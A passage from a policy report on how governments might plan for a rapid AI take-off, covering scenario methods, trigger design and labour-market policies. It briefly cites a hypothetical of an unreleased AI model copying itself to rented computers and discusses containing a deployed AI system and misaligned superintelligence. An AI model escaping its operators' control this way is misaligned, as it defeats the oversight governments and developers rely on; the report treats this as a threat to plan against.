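Research also needs physical experiments, which are harder to speed up. A footnote in the paper describes a model in which additional researchers soon run out of useful things to do. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast in that model, even without accounting for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that including this difficulty would leave their conclusion in doubt.

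They reply that average progress could still be very fast if fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced rapidly while medicine made no progress. But which fields advance matters more to governments than the average. Parliaments would have little to decide after a century of progress in pure mathematics, but a decade's worth of progress in drones or engineered viruses in a single year could overwhelm them.

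A further objection is that governments could leave most of these problems to AI. On this view, if superintelligent AI is misaligned, other preparations won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems, such as searching for new drugs. But other problems would arise before superintelligent AI existed, for example if a small group used less advanced AI to seize power. Some agreements are also easier to reach early. Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

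This reply is persuasive for treaties and institutions that take years to build. It is less helpful for detailed rules about technologies that don't exist yet, because officials could easily prepare for the wrong technologies.

### Could AI speed up government?

AI could shorten several steps of a government's response. It could read a security inbox continuously, summarise thousands of comments, draft laws and estimate their effects. In an afternoon, ministers could compare options that would now take a department months to analyse.

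AI would save less time where people have to agree. If AI had handled the Australian government's side of the Medicare breach instantly, the prime minister's office would have known after 83 days instead of 92. The AI Act took 39 months to pass. If a third of that time had gone to drafting and analysis, and AI had done that work instantly, the Act would still have taken 26 months. Twenty-seven governments would still have had to agree, and citizens and companies would still have needed time to object.

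Governments would also need access to good AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend changing procurement rules and training staff early. Australia's government has told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models for cyber defence. That may be good advice for agencies that still have systems to repair, but an agency that waits too long to adopt AI would be unfamiliar with it when a crisis came.

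### States that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing more of government to AI could weaken states' reasons to serve their citizens, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. In its account, states serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without force. Governments have therefore had reasons to educate people and give them rights. Those reasons would weaken if AI did this work and generated most of the tax revenue.

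Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. They also point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and that governments must worry about losing their support. AI systems under a government's control would remove both limits.

Tax revenue would shift gradually from wages to capital. At the illustrative rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income, wages provide 75% of revenue when the labour share is 60%, and still 57% when it is 40%. Capital provides more than wages only once the labour share falls below a third. A take-off could speed up this shift, leaving workers less time to use their economic importance to bargain for lasting protections.

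Kulveit and colleagues argue that courts, voters and markets may not keep each other in check, because influence between institutions can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and public opinion. Solving one problem can worsen another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it protects their incomes but gains power over them.

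This is a real danger, but the comparison with oil states doesn't prove it is inevitable. Norway has earned large sums from oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, including their own children. There has not yet been a society that needs hardly anyone's work, so what would happen in one is unknown.

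*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the paper, for an assumption it shares with several similar accounts, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The two trends may be connected. Workers who fear for their jobs can vote for limits on AI while they still have power, and companies could lose customers if enough people lose their wages.

The two 2025 papers have different implications for how much of government to automate. Faster government would help with the rush of decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, but it could also create the dependence on AI that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The risk depends on the task. If an AI system reads the security inbox, it saves 36 hours and people still make every decision. A system that decides who receives benefits could save far more time, but if the agency then dismissed its caseworkers,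 nobody there could hear an appeal or take the work back.

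## How governments plan without knowing the speed

Finance ministries usually plan from a forecast. They take the most likely path for wages and growth, set a budget to fit it and keep some money in reserve. This works because they know from the record of past forecasts roughly how large the errors tend to be. There is no such record for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most work, because it has never happened.

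Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, gives an example from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The median date for machines taking over all human labour was 2116, so an official could defend planning around either 2047 or 2116.

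Planning for the most likely event can fail even when planners have roughly the right event in mind. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. An assessment made in 2026 would therefore leave out a take-off that might begin in 2029, however much damage it could do.

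Scenario planners start from the policy instead and ask in which futures it would fail. People who disagree about how likely a take-off is can still agree that a particular benefits system would collapse in one. Defence planners have long worked this way. They prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, for example, without first settling how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts are still useful, because trends in computing power and investment provide information about what is coming.

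### From a scenario to a plan

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its scenarios: backcasting, stress-testing and testing against shocks.

Backcasting starts with the future a department wants and works backwards to the present. Suppose ministers want every displaced worker in 2030 to receive income support within a month. The payment system must be running by 2029, which means tests in 2028, a law in 2027 and a decision almost at once. Departments also separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence. For example, the UK can build a payment system itself, but it can't decide when American companies release their models.

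In a stress test, a department checks how one policy would fare in each of the five scenarios. A scheme that retrains payroll clerks for other office work could do well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where most office jobs survive. It would probably fail in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where other office jobs are disappearing too. The department might then add courses in care or construction, where jobs hold up comparatively well even in Take-Off. It would also ask who gains and loses in each scenario, and what it should start, stop or change today.

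A shock interrupts a scenario partway through. It can be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event that nobody expected. The guidance gives an example of each: safety checks on AI fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence for every use, the large technology companies fall behind, or the whole world agrees on safety standards. A department could also treat the take-off itself as a shock. It could start with the Augmented Growth scenario, where the labour market is orderly, and suppose that AI research suddenly accelerates in 2028. This would isolate the effect of speed, which the finished scenarios don't do.

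### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Because it assumed AI would be highly capable, it dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that the open questions for health and care were how the UK would use and govern advanced AI and whether the country would keep the value.

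The department then translated four of the remaining uncertainties into its own terms:

- Access: does the system have the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale?
- Security: can rules manage the risks without making the UK uncompetitive?
- Adoption: does using AI build British expertise, or tie the service to one supplier's platform?
- Global cooperation: does the UK build its AI or buy it, and how much say does it have over international standards?

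The team looked at how each scenario would affect patients, staff, the health system, social care and fairness, so that it could compare the answers.

To check the scenarios, the team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and officials across government. It asked them whether each future was credible and complete, and what opportunities and dangers it might bring. It then anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios. Such interviews can expose details that hospital managers would find implausible, or problems that everyone had missed. But they can't show that a scenario is likely, and people who sell AI to hospitals have an interest in futures where hospitals depend on it.

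Assuming high capability saved the department work, but it also excluded Slow Burn, which would have been a useful test of its plans. A plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will read the scans might look sensible in all three remaining futures and fail badly in Slow Burn. The department also left labour displacement out of its uncertainties and considered it only in the questions about staff, although mass unemployment would affect both how many people want to work in care and how many need treatment.

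### The Ottawa workshop

A Canadian exercise focused much more on extreme futures. On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers combined five trajectories for AI capability, from a stall to superintelligence, with two levels of human control and three levels of competition (many leading developers, a few or one), which gave 30 possible futures.

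The organisers chose five futures. In one, AI progress stalls, and in another it is rapid but stops just short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence: rival systems under human control, a single system under human control, and at least one system that nobody controls. The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, which they thought highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

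CIGI sorted responses into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Monitoring AI incidents and supporting displaced workers are no-regrets policies. One participant compared preparing for a rogue AI to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. The necessary bets include a new system for distributing income after extreme job losses and an international agreement that could halt work on superintelligence.

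Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets. CIGI argues that they may have to implement both as soon as possible because AI could advance suddenly. It says that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a good reason to have a plan but a weaker reason to carry out every bet at once. Some bets also conflict. The bet for a stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while those for rapid progress include international limits on adoption.

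Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, helped run the discussions and later published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026).

### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

How much a government should spend on a 5% chance depends on what each policy would cost in each future. Suppose it has three options for helping people who lose their jobs to AI. It can wait and pass a law if unemployment rises. It can prepare by building a payment system now and leaving it switched off. Or it can act now, with large payments and training programmes starting next year. The invented figures below are total costs in billions of pounds, including public money and the harm to people who get too little help.

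| | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 35 | 120 | 51.7 | 80 |
| Prepare | 10 | 30 | 65 | 35.0 | 25 |
| Act now | 30 | 30 | 40 | 33.3 | 30 |

Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision for the future that occurs. In a take-off, waiting costs 120 and acting now costs 40, so the regret from waiting is 80. Acting now has the lowest average cost, but preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. Planners of long-lived infrastructure often choose by worst-case regret, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), because they can't easily estimate the probability of outcomes such as British homes using hydrogen for heating.

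The simple average gives a take-off a weight of one third, which is more than most economists would give it. The next table varies that weight and splits the rest equally between the other two futures.

| Weight on take-off | Wait | Prepare | Act now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.5 | 20.5 | 30.1 | Wait |
| 5% | 22.6 | 22.3 | 30.5 | Prepare |
| 14% | 31.9 | 26.3 | 31.4 | Prepare |
| 33% | 51.7 | 35.0 | 33.3 | Act now |

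Waiting is cheapest if the chance of a take-off is below about 4%, and acting now is cheapest if it is above about 29%. Preparing is cheapest in between, so two officials who put the chance at 6% and 25% could still agree to prepare. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave rapid progress a 14% chance, which also falls within this range.

At a 5% weight on take-off, preparing saves less than £0.4 billion compared with waiting. If waiting cost £240 billion in a take-off instead of £120 billion, preparing would be cheapest from a weight of 1.4%. CIGI's argument therefore depends at least as much on the size of the damage as on the probability of a take-off.

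*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) shows that when officials choose by regret, their choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. If ministers rule out waiting, preparing becomes the cheapest option in the slow future, and the largest regret from acting now falls from 30 to 20. The largest regret from preparing is still 25, so acting now becomes the recommended choice, although neither policy has changed. Officials could manipulate the result by adding an option that nobody wants. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost avoids this problem, but in this example the result then depends only on the take-off column, so the recommendation would be to act now even if a take-off were almost impossible.

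### Designing a trigger

Preparing a policy helps only if the government starts it in time. A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that starts a prepared policy. Participants in Ottawa asked for objective milestones with a response attached to each. The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would know which future they were heading for, but leaves them to choose the measures.

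Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any plan based on slow progress if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or does more than half of AI research. The software milestone may be close. If the trend in METR's November tasks continues, the best model could complete two-week projects with a 50% success rate by the spring of 2027. But a minister who expected 90% could deny that AI had passed the milestone.

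Such disputes can block action altogether, as Mengesha and colleagues note of climate negotiations. AI companies have a similar problem with their "if-then commitments", promises to take specific safety measures if a model reaches a specified level of ability. The levels differ between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has reached one. A government's trigger should therefore specify the test, the body that runs it and the success rate.

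A plan should also name who acts. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers. Someone has to detect the copying, and an agency with the legal power to shut the computers down has to take charge. For income support, the statistics office might publish the figure, the finance minister confirm it within a week, and the benefits agency start paying. Parliament could then vote after three months on whether to continue.

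A threshold set too low causes false alarms, and one set too high triggers the alarm late or never. Suppose the chance of a take-off is 14%. A low threshold would trigger the alarm in 90% of take-offs and 20% of other futures, while a high threshold would trigger it in 60% of take-offs and 5% of other futures.

| Outcome | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 12.6% | 8.4% |
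| False alarm | 17.2% | 4.3% |
| Missed take-off | 1.4% | 5.6% |

More than half of the sensitive trigger's alarms would be false. It would still be the better choice if missing a take-off did more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm (12.9 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 3.1). A false alarm costs little if the government responds by updating a computer system, but a great deal if it responds by paying millions of people. So a government could use a sensitive trigger, such as a jump in AI capability, to start preparations, and a stricter one based on job losses to start payments.

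### Why unemployment may be too slow

Unemployment is an obvious trigger for income support because it measures much of the harm directly, but it rises late. Employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, and school-leavers who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Britain's headline rate is also a three-month average published about six weeks after the period ends, so the information is on average about three months old when it is published.

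Suppose AI has added one percentage point to unemployment after three years, and the increase doubles every year after that. The government needs two years to build a payment system, but one month to switch on one that is already built.

| Trigger | System | Delay before payments | Added unemployment by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not built | 27 months | 9.5 points |
| 1 point | Not built | 27 months | 4.8 points |
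| 2 points | Ready | 4 months | 2.5 points |
| 1 point | Ready | 4 months | 1.3 points |

Having the system ready helps more than halving the threshold. A one-point trigger would also go off in many ordinary recessions.

Sarma and colleagues say that workforce policies can respond to observed effects such as displacement. In this example, that advice is safe only if the government has already built the response. They warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They recommend continuously tracking several early signs, including the length of tasks AI can complete, its scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much it helps them. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant sign of a sudden acceleration, but AI companies hold the data and may not want to share it.

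### Objections to the British scenarios

Leaving out likelihoods makes the scenarios harder to use. A department with a limited budget can't prepare equally for five futures, and if nobody gives it probabilities, it will supply its own, perhaps without noticing. The health department in effect gave slow progress a probability of zero. The Government Office for Science replies that deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, can't be resolved by more data or calculation. Official probabilities could also tempt departments to plan only for the most likely future. As a reasonable compromise, each department could publish the probability at which its decision would change, such as the 4% and 29% in the example. Experts could then debate whether the probability is above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

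Leaving out the UK government's response makes the scenarios usable for testing policies, but it may also exaggerate the harms, because a real government would react if unemployment passed recession levels. Departments that test their plans separately may also count on the same people or money. The health department might plan to recruit displaced office workers as carers while another department plans to retrain them as builders. A second round that tested all the departments' responses in the same scenario would expose such conflicts.

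Readers may also remember vivid stories and plan for those. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the emergency agency FEMA concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations openly made a similar choice. It built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely. Someone who read only the finished stories could conclude that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

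Vivid scenarios can also correct the opposite mistake of planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable, which Sarma and colleagues warn against. A dull description of a take-off might not persuade anyone to prepare for one. To limit bias, Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no dimensions in advance and, for each type of threat, look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. When several scenarios fit a combination, they pick the most severe, and they concede that their collection resembles Take-Off more than Slow Burn.

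Mengesha and colleagues mainly criticise the British report for exploring possible worlds without working out what the government must be able to do in them, a step the Government Office for Science leaves to departments. As a trial, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against their own scenarios. Under most rules for setting priorities, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, the ability to contain an AI system already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while the ability to mobilise institutions qualified in only 4%. At most two people rated each capability, so the ranking only illustrates the method.

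## Policies proposed for a rapid transition

Until 2026, AI's effect on jobs barely featured in American politics. By that summer, politicians, think tanks and AI companies were proposing policies that ranged from retraining to a public share in AI companies. Nearly all the proposals are old ideas, so there is evidence about how well many of them work. But most of that evidence comes from times when displaced workers could eventually find other jobs. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, only half of displaced workers find other jobs, and some of the most popular policies would do little for the rest.

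| Policy | Who gets help | Earliest effect | If there are few jobs to move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on automation | People in protected jobs | About a year | Helps while the limit lasts |
| Retraining | Displaced workers who can study | 1–3 years | Mostly fails |
| Longer unemployment benefit | People with a recent work record | Weeks | Helps until it runs out |
| Wage insurance | People who take a lower-paid job | Months | Fails for those without a job |
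| Shorter hours | People who still have a job | Weeks to years | Shares out the remaining work |
| Public jobs | People able to do the work | Months to years | Helps |
| Cash payments | Everyone, or everyone on a low income | Months to years | Helps |
| Taxes on capital or AI use | Nobody directly | 1–2 years | Pays for other policies |
| Public ownership of AI wealth | All citizens | Decades | Helps once the fund is large |

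The times are rough estimates for a government that has not prepared.

### What the main plans disagree about

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that governments use four kinds of policy at once: "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that soften the loss of a job, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth. AI Frontiers arranges its roadmap by time instead. It starts with wage insurance, retraining and better benefits, moves on to tax reform and support for vulnerable industries, and leaves public ownership and free basic services for the long term.

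Google DeepMind has published two reviews titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for its DeepMind Institute, judges eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and welfare, how well they hold up across scenarios and how feasible they are. The other, a research paper, compares 24 policies and recommends a phased plan built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, is more concerned with what to do now. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today.

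The plans differ most on whether to restrain automation. Brookings would restrain it, but doesn't want to discourage the use of AI in general. The AI Frontiers roadmap proposes no such restraints and relies on subsidies for socially valuable work, stronger unions and AI designed to assist people.

They also differ on when to guarantee people an income. DeepMind's research paper bases its whole plan on a guarantee, while AI Frontiers discusses universal payments mainly as a long-term measure. The order matters little if the transition takes thirty years. But in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts in 2029 and half of displaced workers have no new job by 2030, so a government that worked through AI Frontiers' phases in turn would still be expanding retraining when it needed to begin universal payments. AI Frontiers expects its phases to overlap, but it still describes making the medium-term investments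 over the next decade.

Jacobs and Imas work for an AI developer, which has an interest in whether governments choose an income guarantee or a brake. A guarantee compensates people after AI has replaced them, whereas a brake reduces the developer's sales. Another developer, Anthropic, has nevertheless said that governments might consider taxes on automation if AI causes measurable job losses. The developer's interest doesn't make the guarantee a bad idea, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence from real programmes than to any company's ranking. DeepMind's research paper made its comparison with an automated "multi-agent" evaluation, which can't replace that evidence.

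### Slowing or steering automation

The simplest way to slow automation is a law that reserves a job for people. In 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, and bills in other states would protect lorry drivers and media workers. Other bills would make employers assess the effect on jobs before they automate. Such laws cost the government little but leave customers worse off, including people who can't afford a human therapist and might have used a cheaper AI one.

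Limits on automation work even when there are no other jobs, because they prevent job losses. Korinek and Suh's model supports this, since wages can keep rising if society reserves enough work for people. However, reserving enough is difficult. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* proposes protecting the role of people in care. Health, social care and education employ more than a fifth of British workers, but these are mostly jobs that AI threatens least. A payroll clerk has no professional licence or patients, and even if a law protected her post, her employer could leave it empty when she retired or buy payroll services from a country without such a law.

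Some policies would steer the use of AI by changing what employers find profitable. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Governments could favour these technologies when they buy software or fund research. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), published by the British think tank IPPR, also recommends incentives for AI that assists people rather than AI that replaces them.

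Acemoglu and his colleagues also want the tax system to stop favouring machines over workers. In Britain, employers pay a 15% tax on each employee's wages above £5,000 a year, so a clerk on £30,000 costs her employer £33,750. Abolishing the tax would save the employer £3,750. That could save her job if an AI system and the people who check its work cost about as much as she does, but not if an AI service did all of her work for £2,000.

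Steers are therefore most useful early in a transition, when AI is still unreliable and expensive to supervise. It is also hard to predict which products will assist people. For example, programmers first used AI to complete lines of code, but within a few years it was writing whole programs.

### Retraining

Retraining is popular with both American parties, but its results are mixed. For decades, the main US programme for displaced workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for training and extended benefits for people who had lost their jobs to imports. In a 2018 study of 300,000 displaced workers, Benjamin Hyman compared people whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. Over ten years, people who received the training earned about $50,000 more in total, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than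 the others. The gains were concentrated in the worst-hit regions, where training helped people move to places and industries with better jobs.

This is encouraging for a shock that hits one region or industry, but in a take-off, office jobs in other cities would be disappearing too.

Some American programmes have done better by training people for a particular industry and working closely with its employers. In randomised trials, they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. But they usually choose applicants carefully and train a few hundred people at a time, so the results may not hold for hundreds of thousands of laid-off office workers. Brookings would direct people towards nursing and the building trades, which have long been short of staff, but warns that training does not directly create good jobs. AI Frontiers adds that nobody is sure which industries to train people for.

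The number of job openings limits how many displaced workers could find new work. If AI displaced 12% of Britain's 30 million employees over two years, 3.6 million people would be looking for work. In late 2025 the country had about 730,000 vacancies at any one time. Employers fill vacancies and advertise new ones throughout the year, so more than 730,000 people could find work, but many of those jobs would go to people who were changing jobs anyway.

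When jobs are scarce, helping one applicant can hurt another. In a large French experiment, unemployed graduates who received intensive help with their job search found stable work faster, but partly at the expense of graduates who received no help, especially where the labour market was weak. In such conditions, a retraining programme could look successful because its students do better than other applicants, even if total employment did not rise.

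Equitable Growth (2026), in a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, cites growing evidence that weak responses to economic disruption fed right-wing populism in several rich countries. The Economic Security Project concludes from the programme that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices. The group also cites a Brookings estimate that 6.1 million Americans in clerical and administrative jobs are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new work. Many of them would need income for much longer than a training course lasts.

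### Longer unemployment benefit

Unemployment benefit can start faster than almost any other policy because the offices and payment systems already exist. It reaches displaced workers even if there are no jobs for them, but only for a limited time. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks. Britain pays people with a sufficient work record about £95 a week, roughly a sixth of what the payroll clerk earned, for up to six months.

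Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that Congress never meant US unemployment insurance to handle large, prolonged disruption or to retrain people. Equitable Growth still wants policymakers to strengthen social insurance now, so that unemployed people can look for work or retrain however the labour market changes.

Longer unemployment benefits can discourage people from looking for work. Most studies found that this effect was small in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when some Americans could claim for 99 weeks. It should matter even less in a take-off, because when jobs are scarce, a job that one person delays taking usually goes to another applicant.

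Eligibility is a bigger problem. Schemes based on past contributions often exclude freelancers and gig workers, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes. They also exclude school-leavers and graduates who have never had a job, and young people are the group whose employment has fallen so far in the occupations most exposed to AI. Many people who do qualify never apply. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to rebuild their membership. Unions already help run unemployment insurance in Denmark and Sweden, but American unions have few members in the office jobs most exposed to AI, so they would have to build much of the system from scratch.

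Experts disagree about whether to create a scheme specifically for people who lose their jobs to AI. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could expand as the harm to workers grows. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers general benefits, because a government might easily protect the wrong people. A government that had subsidised radiologists when experts expected AI to replace them would have wasted the money. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also aims to help people who lose a job for any reason.

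General benefits are a better option than benefits reserved for workers who lose their jobs to AI. To get Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers had to wait while officials investigated whether imports had caused their job losses. Economists with the payroll records of millions of people can't yet say how much of the fall in young people's employment AI has caused, so a benefits officer could hardly determine whether AI caused one clerk's job loss.

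Benefits are also well suited to advance planning. Powell and Jung listed another IPPR paper as forthcoming in 2026, on preparing for AI's disruption of jobs as one would for a pandemic. The analogy fits payment systems well because they must be in place before an emergency and may go unused for years.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. If a payroll clerk's salary falls from £30,000 to £22,000 when she changes jobs, a scheme that covers half the loss pays her £4,000 a year for a limited period. Wage insurance encourages people to take a job quickly instead of waiting for one that matches their old wage.

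Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to American workers who were at least 50 and earned no more than $50,000 in their new job. It covered half the drop in their wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The age limit let researchers compare workers just above it with those just below. According to AI Frontiers, the scheme raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself, because workers paid more tax and claimed less in benefits.

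The cost of a similar scheme in Britain depends on how many people lose their jobs, how many find new ones and how much less the new jobs pay. In April 2025 the median full-time employee earned about £39,000 a year, according to the Office for National Statistics, and employers had about 30 million people on their payrolls. The table assumes the scheme covers half of lost pay for two years, with no cap or age limit. The small case uses the 25% loss of earnings that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in Pennsylvania. The large case uses 40%, because people tend to lose more when unemployment is high. It also assumes that half of displaced workers find no job, as in Take-Off.

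| | Small displacement | Large displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who lose their jobs | 1% (300,000) | 12% (3.6 million) |
| Share who find new jobs | 90% | 50% |
| Loss of pay in the new job | 25% | 40% |
| Insurance per person over two years | £9,750 | £15,600 |
| **Total cost of wage insurance** | **£2.6 billion** | **£28.1 billion** |
| People without a job, who receive none | 30,000 | 1.8 million |
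| Cost of paying them half their old wage for two years | £1.2 billion | £70.2 billion |

This example assumes that everyone loses their job at the same time and that those who find another do so immediately. It also uses full-time pay for everyone, which makes the cost somewhat too high because many employees work part-time. A £10,000 cap like the American one would reduce the cost in the large case to £18 billion.

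Even in the large case, wage insurance looks affordable only because it excludes half the people who need help. Twelve times as many people lose their jobs as in the small case, and sixty times as many receive nothing. Supporting the excluded people as well would bring the total cost to £98 billion over two years, or about 1.6% of GDP a year, compared with about £70 billion for the pandemic wage scheme.

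The American wage insurance scheme would probably also save the government less in a rapid transition, when more people would be competing for each job. The government gains a taxpayer when the insurance persuades someone to take a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, but if ten people want the job, the insurance only changes which of them the government has to support.

### Shorter hours and public jobs

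If AI removes 12% of the work in an office, cutting the working week from 37.5 hours to 33 would keep everyone employed. Their pay would fall by 12% unless hourly wages rose by about 14%, which the employer could afford if AI had raised output per hour by as much.

Under Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme, employers cut hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces at least 60% of the take-home pay that employees lose. AI Frontiers notes that Germany was the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The roadmap presents Kurzarbeit as a kind of wage insurance, but wage insurance helps people after they have changed jobs, while Kurzarbeit protects them in the jobs they already have. The scheme can start within weeks and suits a temporary fall in demand, but if AI has taken over the work for good, the state is paying people to wait for work that won't return.

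A permanently shorter week avoids that problem, but it spreads work only among people who can do it, so shorter hours for plumbers create no openings for a payroll clerk. Economists still disagree about whether France's 35-hour week created any jobs.

Brookings considers recent trials of a four-day week encouraging. In the 2022 British trial, 61 companies cut hours without cutting pay, and most kept the new schedule. But the companies had volunteered, and employees were supposed to produce as much in four days as they had in five. This benefits the staff but leaves no extra work for anyone else. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI, suggests giving companies an incentive to keep their staff, such as taxes or a shorter week (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes (2025), in *Molly Kinder and Christy Hoffman discuss how workers can shape the use*).

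The state can also employ people itself. Edwards (2026) suggests letting unemployed Americans choose public work instead of benefits, for example in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. South Korea's public jobs scheme for older people employed about 840,000 over-60s in 2021. This approach works when private jobs are scarce, and it gives people company and a daily routine as well as an income.

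Public jobs need supervisors, premises and useful tasks, so they cost more per person than benefits and take longer to start. In a take-off, AI might be able to do much of the office work that a government could offer, which would leave care, conservation and other work that must be done in person. Edwards considers health insurance the main obstacle to long-term support in the United States, because many Americans get it through their employer. A laid-off worker there may need more help with medical bills than with rent.

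### Cash payments

A universal basic income pays every adult the same amount, whether or not they work, so it would still work in a world with few jobs. It also reaches freelancers, carers and school-leavers, and nobody has to prove that they lost their job to AI. Its weakness is its cost, since paying £12,000 a year to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would take £660 billion, or about 22% of GDP, before any savings on existing benefits.

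The negative income tax that anchors DeepMind's plan is narrower. If G is the guaranteed income and t is the rate at which the state withdraws it, a person who earns E receives

G − t × E

until the payment reaches zero. With G = £12,000 and t = 50%, someone with no earnings gets £12,000, someone who earns £10,000 gets £7,000, and payments stop at £24,000. Supporting the 1.8 million jobless people in the large case would cost £21.6 billion a year, though the total would be higher because many other people have low incomes. A basic income financed by higher taxes can leave everyone with the same final income, but the government has to collect far more money and pay much of it back to the same people.

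Britain already has something close to a negative income tax. Universal Credit gives a single adult about £425 a month before help with rent, and takes back 55p for each extra pound of take-home pay. But it excludes people with savings above £16,000 and counts a partner's income, so a laid-off accountant could get nothing. Raising the payment and relaxing those rules would be much quicker than building a new system.

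Trials of cash payments have mostly found small effects on work. In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they reported better wellbeing and worked slightly more. Alaska has paid all its residents an annual dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and economists have found no fall in total employment, although more people work part-time.

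None of these programmes paid a whole population enough to live on, and people in the trials knew that the money would stop. None of the programmes took place while jobs were disappearing everywhere. If that happened, a small reduction in work would do less harm, but the payments would have to last much longer. Landlords in crowded cities might also raise rents if everyone received the payments.

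Free services could cover part of what people need. AI Frontiers mentions health care, child care and education, and gives the British health service, Finland's universities and Vienna's public housing as examples. AI could make medical advice and tutoring very cheap, but it would lower housing costs much less, so people without wages would still need cash.

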